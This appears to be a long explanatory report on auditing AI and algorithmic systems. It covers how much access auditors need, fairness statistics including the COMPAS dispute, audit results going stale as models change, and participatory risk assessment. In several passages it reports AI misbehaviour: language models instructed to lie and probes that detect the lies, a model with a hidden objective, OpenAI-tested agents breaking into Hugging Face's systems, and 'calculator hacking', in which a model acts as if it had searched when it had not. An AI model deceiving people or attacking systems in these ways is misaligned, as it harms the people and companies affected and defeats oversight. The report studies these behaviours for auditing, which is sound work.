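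The other two tasks were to detect false answers. Goyal and colleagues scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

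The second task tested whether the probe could detect false answers from a developer. An auditor might ask how a model would treat one loan applicant, and a dishonest developer might send back the answer for a similar applicant whom the model approved. With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The substitution was detectable because the simulated developer also sent the internals for the substitute applicant. Goyal and colleagues did not test a developer who invents matching internals. This kind of cheating is less of a risk for auditors who pose as ordinary users, because the developer can't tell which answers to falsify.

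The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some conversations an instruction told the model to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie if the model then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Average AUROC depended on both access and data:

| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
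| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer improved the probe's score more than a thirtyfold increase in data did, but each additional layer added 0.01 or less. The value of access also varied between models. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral.

Even a detector that scores 0.98 can flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. It might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would then flag 93 lies and 693 honest replies.

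The probes also did badly on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has announced a harmful purpose. With the most training data and every layer, they averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On one unfamiliar kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of the instruction to deceive, which other lies lack.

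A regulator auditing selection rates could therefore reasonably accept black-box access and insist on many queries. Black-box access would not be enough if the regulator needed to check that the developer's answers were real. The results on unfamiliar lies also weaken the sycophancy example, since a classifier may find no trace of the user's politics only because the auditor trained it on the wrong conversations.

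The experiments are a first attempt, and the numbers won't carry over directly to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input and were trained on artificial data. The probes were trained on more than a thousand similar models with known answers, but a real auditor usually has one model and doesn't know the answer. A better-designed probe might also do more with the same resources.

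None of the three tasks involves searching for rare failures or using documents, which are a large part of Casper and colleagues' case. Goyal and colleagues do cite an experiment in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The successful team had both weights and data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

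### Why anonymised data can hide a disparity

The fairness gap in these experiments compares predictions for two groups, whether or not the predictions are right. The audit in the invented city also required knowing which claimants were honest. That information is in the city's records about individuals, which privacy law protects most strictly, and an auditor cannot get it from queries or weights.

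In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in which the auditor received data with various privacy protections. One simulation tested whether a tool that advises on parole favours White defendants. The simplest protection, releasing only totals for each group, can work well if the organisation chooses the right groups, but the auditor can't regroup the data afterwards.

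In the city's sample, the model flags 6% of honest lone parents and 2% of other honest households. Suppose the city publishes the totals only by the claimant's sex, and women make up 350 of the 400 honest lone parents and 650 of the 1,500 other honest claimants. The totals would show that the model flags 34 of 1,000 honest women (3.4%) and 20 of 900 honest men (2.2%). An auditor would see that women are flagged about one and a half times as often as men, but couldn't tell from these totals that lone parents are flagged three times as often as other households.

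Totals can also reveal something about individuals when a group is small. Differential privacy addresses this by adding a little random noise to each published figure. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors could still measure disparities accurately from such figures. But the noise distorts rates more in small groups. If it typically shifts a count by two, the 24 flagged lone parents become 22 or 26, and the rate stays close to 6%. The model flagged three of the 50 lone fathers, so the same noise could put their rate anywhere from 2% to 10%.

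Two other protections, synthetic data and minimised data, did worse. Synthetic data consists of invented individuals who statistically resemble the real ones, and in the simulations it tended to make disparities look smaller than they were. Minimised data leaves out or coarsens details that the auditor supposedly doesn't need. If the model uses exact ages and the auditor gets only age bands, the auditor is no longer testing the system as the city runs it. Minimised data led auditors to underestimate disparities more often than complete data did. A disparity found in minimised data therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but finding none is weak evidence of fairness.

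Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish group totals as a minimum and also let auditors analyse the full records in a secure data environment, where they can run calculations without taking the records away. The city's auditor could then add lone parents as a category after claimants at the workshop raised the possibility.

### Objections from developers, and some replies

Developers object to deeper access mainly because of trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The safeguards under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching the evaluators would protect secrets but also show the company what they were looking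 for.

Privacy and security are also reasons to limit auditors' access. Training data and user logs contain personal information, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. But these risks also exist without white-box access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train cheaper copies of a model on its answers.

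Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a risk but doubt that auditors are the main source. AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may take more knowledge with them than a visiting auditor would. They also suggest that developers may refuse access because an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to bad publicity or lawsuits.

Developers can give access while limiting the risk in several ways. They can host auditors in a secure room on their own premises, as nuclear facilities do for International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. They can also grant access in stages, starting with queries and opening more of the system if the results raise questions. Or they can offer a remote interface through which auditors run calculations on the weights but can't copy them. Auditors might develop their tests on a mock version of the model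 and send them to the developer to run on the real one. These remote interfaces are hard to design because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Cryptographic proofs would reveal less. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes one version of the model without disclosing it. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed model computed it from the auditor's input. An answer for a substitute applicant would fail the check, so the auditor could catch this kind of cheating without seeing any hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues cite two designs for such "trustless" audits. But these proofs wouldn't expose failures that nobody thought to test for, and the auditor would still need to confirm that customers are using the committed model.

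Auditors who work without permission need legal protection more than technical tools. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes how companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them from gathering data. In it, the researcher Deb Raji proposes that an oversight board certify outside auditors and that the US Federal Trade Commission share its own access with them. Under a simpler "safe harbour", companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. That promise wouldn't give researchers access to company records, so they would also need a right of access, such as the one EU law gives them to some data from large platforms.

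### The review of the Hugging Face incident

Most access to leading models depends on negotiation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its access.

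| Resource | Terms |
|---|---|
| People | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, covering 26 June to 13 July |
| Main model involved | No queries |
| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of messages, which OpenAI retrieved |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Computing power | About $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models |
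| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |

Access grew during the review. OpenAI had agreed to two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers had no power to demand more time, but after they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for four more days in total, and provided a much fuller set of transcripts. METR says both return visits led to substantial revisions, so a report based on only the first two days would have been noticeably worse.

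The three researchers could not have read so many long transcripts in six days, so they used an OpenAI model for most of the analysis. That model was one of those under review, and METR warns that it often made mistakes, which were hard to catch.

OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the main model with one instruction changed, as an auditor would in a paired test. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. A regulator deciding whether the company could safely resume such tests would want answers to all these questions.

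METR says in its opening statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR also admits to worrying that a published review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but a reviewer with a legal right to return would have had less reason to worry.

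### Evaluators inside the company

More routine testing has usually happened just before a model's release. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is too late, since a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by querying the model. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to do this kind of work itself, but the Hugging Face incident did happen during internal testing.

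Companies can also decline to be tested. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Later that month, the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

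Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days after that story appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

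OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and said the agreements met its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Even with fuller access, the argument over publication would remain, because an evaluator may see evidence that they cannot show to anyone else. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can be what companies regard as their most valuable secrets.

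## What can an audit result prove, and for how long?

An audit result supports some conclusions much better than others, however much access the auditor gets. The invented city's fraud model illustrates four claims about a system that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | The model flags honest lone parents more often than other honest households | A sound test that finds the flaw |
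| A flaw is absent | The model never flags anyone because of a misspelt address | No amount of testing alone, though tests can limit how often it happens |
| The system meets a standard | Flag rates for honest households in any two groups differ by at most two percentage points | A precise standard and enough cases |
| The system is acceptable | The city should keep using the model | A judgement about its harms, its benefits and the alternatives |

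Audits are best at showing that a flaw exists. One reproducible case proves that a system can fail in a particular way, however often it succeeds elsewhere. A disparity between groups takes more cases to establish. In the city's sample, the gap between honest lone parents and other honest households would almost never arise by chance, but its size is less certain. Only 54 honest households were flagged, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5. The council committee can therefore be confident that there is a disparity, but not that it is threefold.

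### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the system failed in 1% of uses, the chance of this result would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. If it failed in 0.3% of uses, the chance would be 0.997^1,000, or about 0.05, so about one such audit in 20 would find no failures. At 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

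If a system passes every test in an audit, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

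The 0.3% limit also requires the tests to be independent. If the auditor sends ten prompts 100 times each, the limit applies only to those ten prompts. For prompts in general, the auditor has a sample of ten, and as many as a quarter of all prompts could still cause failures.

How much a clean result proves also depends on how reliably the audit detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reported no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the software that grades a model's answers catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Results also depend on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which used 9,000 responses from each model, the gap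 between models varied with the definition, partly because some definitions counted gibberish as a failure.

Finally, the limit covers only inputs like those in the test, and a system may behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't find

An auditor can learn more from a test by measuring how close each answer came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They could estimate this by sending the query many times, but they mostly used the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which requires grey-box access. They then extrapolated the trend from the ten riskiest queries in the test to a larger number of queries.

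For example, the riskiest query in 100 might produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts (10⁴), and the riskiest in 1,000 might do so once in 1,000 (10³). The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries. The exponent for the riskiest query in 10,000 would then be 2.25, or one dangerous answer in about 180 attempts. For the riskiest in 100,000, it would be 1.69, or one in about 50.

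When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A tenfold error is large, but a count of zero failures would have given no forecast. The method also depends on future queries resembling those in the test.

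In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether simulated conversations could predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then compared the rates with those in real conversations after the new model's release.

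The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. What users asked had not changed much. Most of the error came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they beat that assumption where rates changed substantially.

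Although this method started with real users' messages, which few outside auditors have, it is likely to miss very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption acts like a legal presumption. An auditor can presume either that a system complies or that it doesn't, until the evidence shows otherwise.

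The two presumptions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same data. Suppose a standard allows a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women to differ by up to ten percentage points. In an employer's records, the tool selected 50% of 300 men and 45% of 300 women. The measured gap is five points, with a margin of error of about 6.7 points (for a one-sided test at the 5% level), so the true gap could be as high as 11.7 points. An auditor who presumes compliance would pass the tool because the data don't establish a gap above ten points, while an auditor who presumes a violation would fail it because the data don't rule one out.

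With 1,200 men and 1,200 women and the same selection rates, the margin shrinks to about 3.3 points, and the tool passes under both presumptions. An honest employer who has to prove compliance therefore benefits from handing over more data, but an employer whom the auditor presumes compliant has an incentive to hand over as little as possible. Rules on the burden of proof need to take account of rules on access, since an auditor who has to prove a violation but can't demand records will rarely be able to do so.

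The evidence required also depends on the claim. Queries may be enough to measure a gap in selection rates, but Cen and Alur say an auditor may need to know more about the model to check whether it has "unlearned" someone's data.

They also criticise New York City's rules on hiring tools for requiring "statistically significant" results without stating whether auditors should presume that a tool complies. A statistically significant result can only be evidence against the starting presumption, so if the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, no amount of data will provide significant proof of compliance.

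If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can reject the presumption that it fails more than 0.3% of the time. No number of tests could reject the presumption that it fails occasionally, so a regulator who wants developers to prove safety by testing has to say what failure rate is tolerable.

### The COMPAS dispute

A system can also meet one reasonable standard and fail another on the same data. Northpointe's COMPAS program scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica journalists obtained two years of the county's scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results, counting scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

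| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the rating meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants who received it were arrested again. Both descriptions of the data were correct, because ProPublica compared false-positive rates (the share of people wrongly flagged among those not arrested again), while Northpointe compared precision (the share of flagged people who were arrested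 again).

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that COMPAS could not have met both sides' fairness criteria. For example, suppose a tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rates, with 50% of people in one group and 30% in the other going on to be arrested again.

In the group with the 50% base rate, 500 people will be arrested again. The tool misses 150 of them and flags 350. Since those 350 must be 70% of everyone it flags, it flags 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group will not be arrested again, so the false-positive rate is 150/500, or 30%.

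In the group with the 30% base rate, the tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who will be arrested again. It must then flag 300 people in total, 90 of them wrongly. Since 700 people in this group will not be arrested again, the false-positive rate is 90/700, or about 13%.

Chouldechova's formula gives the same results for any base rate p:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

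If two groups have equal precision and miss rates but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The developer could raise the lower false-positive rate to 30% by flagging 120 more people in that group who will not be arrested again. The tool would then flag 210 people correctly and 210 wrongly, so its precision for that group would fall to 50%. A judge would have to interpret a flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

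Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. A score of, say, 60% should mean a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups, people who will be arrested again should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who won't. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human judges wouldn't remove the conflict.

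Fairness audits are still useful despite this conflict, because they can show that one tool is worse than another on every measure. But an auditor can't report that a system is fair without saying which measure they used and why. In the city, for example, the model might have correctly flagged 24 dishonest lone parents and 30 other dishonest claimants. Half of its flags in each group would then be right, and the vendor could call the model fair even though it flags honest lone parents three times as often as other honest claimants.

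One reason to prefer ProPublica's measure for this model is that an honest claimant who is falsely flagged loses six weeks of payments. A caseworker with time for only 50 investigations might care more about precision, and statistics can't determine whether the claimant or the caseworker should choose the measure.

The measures also respond differently to errors in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake had inflated the share of reoffenders in one of ProPublica's datasets. Correcting it lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changed the precision figures but had little effect on the false-positive rates, which depend only on people who were not arrested again, so ProPublica's main finding still held despite a serious error. However, both sides used arrests as evidence of reoffending. If the police were more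 likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, neither measure would show how well COMPAS predicted crime.

### What happens after the score

Whether a system is acceptable also depends on what people do with its output. Chouldechova points out that some American courts use risk scores to set penalties and others use them to offer help. A false positive could mean a longer sentence in one place and an unnecessary meeting with a social worker in another. Suppose a high-risk flag adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false-positive rate is 30% in one group and 13% in another. Among people who would not have been arrested again, those in the first group would serve about two months longer on average. The error rates would be the same if a flag led only to a meeting with a social worker.

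An auditor who tests only the model will also miss how staff change its effects. Suppose the city's caseworkers override a quarter of the flags on honest lone parents and half of those on other honest households. The model's flag rates of 6% and 2% become suspension rates of 4.5% and 1%, so the ratio between the two groups rises from 3 to 4.5. If caseworkers were more lenient with lone parents, the gap could disappear, but querying the model would give the same result in both cases.

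In Broward County, ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but the county didn't use it. An auditor could have approved the women's version without learning anything about how the county assessed women.

Auditors therefore have to define where the system begins and ends. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules don't specify whether a bias audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Auditing the whole process requires the model's outputs, records of final decisions, and interviews with staff. Even then, the auditor can establish how many honest households lose payments but not how many the city should tolerate.

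### The audit that outlived its models

An audit result also describes a system only at the time of the test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly results go out of date by running the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The three rounds used 248,400 queries in total.

Facchini had language models act as investors. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The main pitch was for a language-learning tool. The profiles differed in the founder's university and in the name, which signalled gender and one of six origins. Facchini sent each of the 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 queries per model and pitch.

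The clearest effect was a premium for elite education. Founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than founders from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. The premium was useful because it was large enough to track over time. Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair.

By September 2026, Facchini could no longer reach three of the four original models as in the first audit.

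| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it in September 2026, then set its shutdown for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI, which hosted it, withdrew it from its on-demand service on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not known |
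| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |

The premium persisted as the models changed, appearing in all 16 runs of the main pitch across models from five companies. In October 2026 Facchini also gave six models six different pitches, and the premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the size of the premium changed. For GPT-4.1, it fell from about 17,000 euros to 13,000 in a year, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A separate premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. The prompts were identical in both years.

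The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is good but not overwhelming. Facchini tested nine effects together and found that the overall pattern had shifted more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the sample and corrects for making nine comparisons. When Facchini ran the model again five weeks later, the elite premium had barely moved. This makes random variation a less likely explanation for the change over the year, but one repeat is too few to measure that variation properly. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it, because the 2025 records don't show which model answered.

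All four successor models differed from the originals in their overall pattern. The most instructive case is DeepSeek's, where the elite premium among founders who got funding fell from about 30,400 euros to 9,400. An auditor who tracked only those amounts would have reported an improvement. But elite founders' lead over others in the rate of getting funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33. When rejections are counted as zero euros, the total premium more than doubled, from about 31,400 euros to 75,100. The two measurements were a year apart, so Facchini can't attribute the whole difference to the new model.

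Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six firms to find out how much warning a deployer gets. The firms promised between zero and six months' notice for established models, with Anthropic promising 60 days. The firms can edit the documents containing these promises, and no contract guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Firms that disclosed a change did so on a web page. For example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. It announced this in a changelog, but customers could keep using the old name.

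The study covers one invented task, and Facchini developed most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. Neither limitation affects the simplest finding, that three of the four audited models became inaccessible within a year.

### When to audit again

Facchini proposes re-auditing when a model changes rather than at fixed intervals. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year. An employer's September 2025 audit of a tool built on Gemini 2.0 Flash would still have been less than a year old in July 2026, after Google had shut the model down. Some laws already tie new assessments to changes in the system. Cen and Alur list the EU's AI Act, which requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and a Canadian directive that requires federal bodies to update their impact assessments when a system changes.

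This makes sense for changes the deployer knows about. To reveal other changes, Facchini wants providers to announce changes in advance and to state in every response which model version produced it. That would have exposed Google's switch. It might not have helped with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the version name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini can't say whether the model had changed or this was normal variation. A deployer could check for unannounced changes by sending the same small set of test queries every week and ordering a full audit if the answers shift.

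A system's behaviour can also change because its users change. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though the largest variations came with new models. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models while they were in use, which may explain some of the variation. Re-auditing only when the model changes would probably catch most of the large changes but miss many smaller ones, so it is still useful to set a maximum time between audits.

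More frequent audits produce more false alarms. If a compliant system has a 5% chance of failing each audit, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly audits. The auditor can keep the overall risk near 5% by reducing the chance of a false alarm in each audit to about 0.4%, but would then need about 75% more cases per audit to detect real violations as reliably.

Facchini also proposes auditing whole classes of models, since the premium outlasted individual models. Auditors could use the results to decide where to look, but they would still need to test the model in use, because the size of the premium varied widely and GPT-5.6 Sol showed none for a climate-technology pitch.

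The invented city could run each new version of the fraud model on its old sample of 2,000 households before switching over. This would be quick and cheap, but the vendor might learn to do well on those particular households, and Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. The old sample would also become less like the current claimants. Caseworkers would therefore have to investigate a new random sample from time to time. The city would also need a new audit if it lowered the score that triggers an investigation, even if the vendor had changed nothing.

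## How is a participatory risk assessment done, and what can it establish?

In a participatory risk assessment, the invented city can put two questions to the people who would know: how much harm a six-week stop in housing benefit does, and whether claimants think the city should score them at all. Repeating the audit can't answer either question. The assessment takes eight steps, from describing the system to giving the findings to someone who must decide what to do about them.

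### The steps, and what can go wrong

The organisers first describe the system and its setting. For the city, this includes the model, the score that triggers an investigation, the caseworkers, the suspension of payments and the letter that announces it. If the organisers describe only the model, participants will discuss software they have never seen and may not bring up the six-week suspension. The description can also start too late, after someone has decided that a problem needs solving. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, had participants ask who had made that decision. The city's claimants might say that a confusing form causes more overpayments than fraud does.

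The organisers then decide who counts as affected. The city's records list claimants but not the landlords who go without rent, or the people who are entitled to the benefit but don't apply because they fear an investigation. An office that invites only people in its records will miss both groups.

How to recruit depends on what the organisers want to learn. Suppose one household in 20 has working hours that change weekly, like the warehouse worker who stopped reporting changes. A random group of 15 households has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of including no such household, and the city would need 59 households for a 95% chance of including at least one. It would be cheaper to ask the advice charity to find a few of these households. A group recruited this way is better for discovering harms but can't show how common they are, because the organisers chose who would be in it.

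Pay matters because unpaid sessions attract people with free time and a strong opinion. The city would also have to make sure the fee didn't reduce anyone's benefit. It should probably let the charity run the sessions, since the warehouse worker can't describe the problem to the benefits office without admitting to breaking its rules.

Next, the organisers explain the system well enough for people to criticise it. If the vendor gives the explanation, claimants may hear that the model is accurate but hear nothing about the disparity for lone parents. Claimants also need to know what the city would do without the model, so that they can judge whether the model is worse.

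To elicit harms, the organisers can ask claimants to describe, day by day, what happens after a flag. Completely open questions tend to bring out familiar worries such as privacy. Worksheets with set headings can lead everyone to the same answers, which Pranav and colleagues suspect happened in their workshop.

Participants then help rank the harms. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, treats severity as a combination of scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and reversibility. It considers probability separately. Claimants are the best source on scale and reversibility. They know, for instance, that a household can repay a loan when its payments resume but may not get back a home it has lost. The auditor's sample is better for scope and probability because it provides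 error rates, which a workshop cannot. If those rates hold for all 40,000 households, the model flags about 1,080 honest ones, including 480 lone parents.

When there are no records, organisers may have to rely on estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the probability of various harms from 24 AI risks over the next five years, because data on many of the risks are limited. Claimants can estimate too, but the city should mark their figures as estimates. It should also be careful about multiplying severity by likelihood. On two five-point scales, an eviction (severity 5, likelihood 1) gets the same score as a rude letter that every claimant receives (severity 1, likelihood 5).

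Averages can hide disagreement. Suppose 12 claimants rate the harm of an unannounced home visit from 1 to 5. Ten rate it 2, while two who have fled violent partners rate it 5. The mean is 2.5, so home visits rank as less harmful than a confusing letter that everyone rates 3. The organisers should therefore record the spread of ratings and the reasons for them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same case for the labels used in safety tests. It cites an experiment in which men rated the same AI responses less toxic than women did, and warns that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

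Finally, the organisers give the findings to someone who has to decide. The city's council committee, for example, could promise to answer each finding in writing before it renews the vendor's contract. Without such a promise, the benefits office might make the easy change, rewriting the letter, and ignore the request to keep paying people during investigations. If the city has already signed a five-year contract, even a sympathetic committee may have little left to decide.

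### Four formal models

Few formal models require all these steps. Canada's federal government requires departments that automate decisions to complete a questionnaire. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment for medical AI. HUDERIA is guidance for public and private organisations. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights.

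| Model | Who takes part | When | What power affected people have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Officials, and anyone they consult | At the start of design and again before launch | None over the decision |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's healthcare assessment | Developers, patients and members of the public | Before developers receive patient data | They advise; a committee can refuse the data |
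| HUDERIA | The organisation and, "as appropriate", affected people | At any stage | They advise, if the organisation includes this step |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer | Before first use | Article 27 gives them no role |

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Four of the 106 concern consultation, and they are worth up to 10 of the 75 mitigation points. A department that gets at least 60 mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15%. The other mitigation questions are worth 65 points, so a department could consult nobody and still get the full reduction. A system with 95 of the 169 risk points (56%) has a "high" impact, but the reduction lowers its score to 48%, which counts as "moderate", and some of the rules on peer review and human involvement are lighter at lower levels.

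Under the tool's instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. On questions about risk, not knowing the answer therefore gives the same score as the lowest risk, and officials who haven't spoken to the people affected will probably know less. The Canadian model's main strength is that departments must publish the final assessment. An immigration lawyer in a report described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reads the published assessments to understand systems that affect clients' cases.

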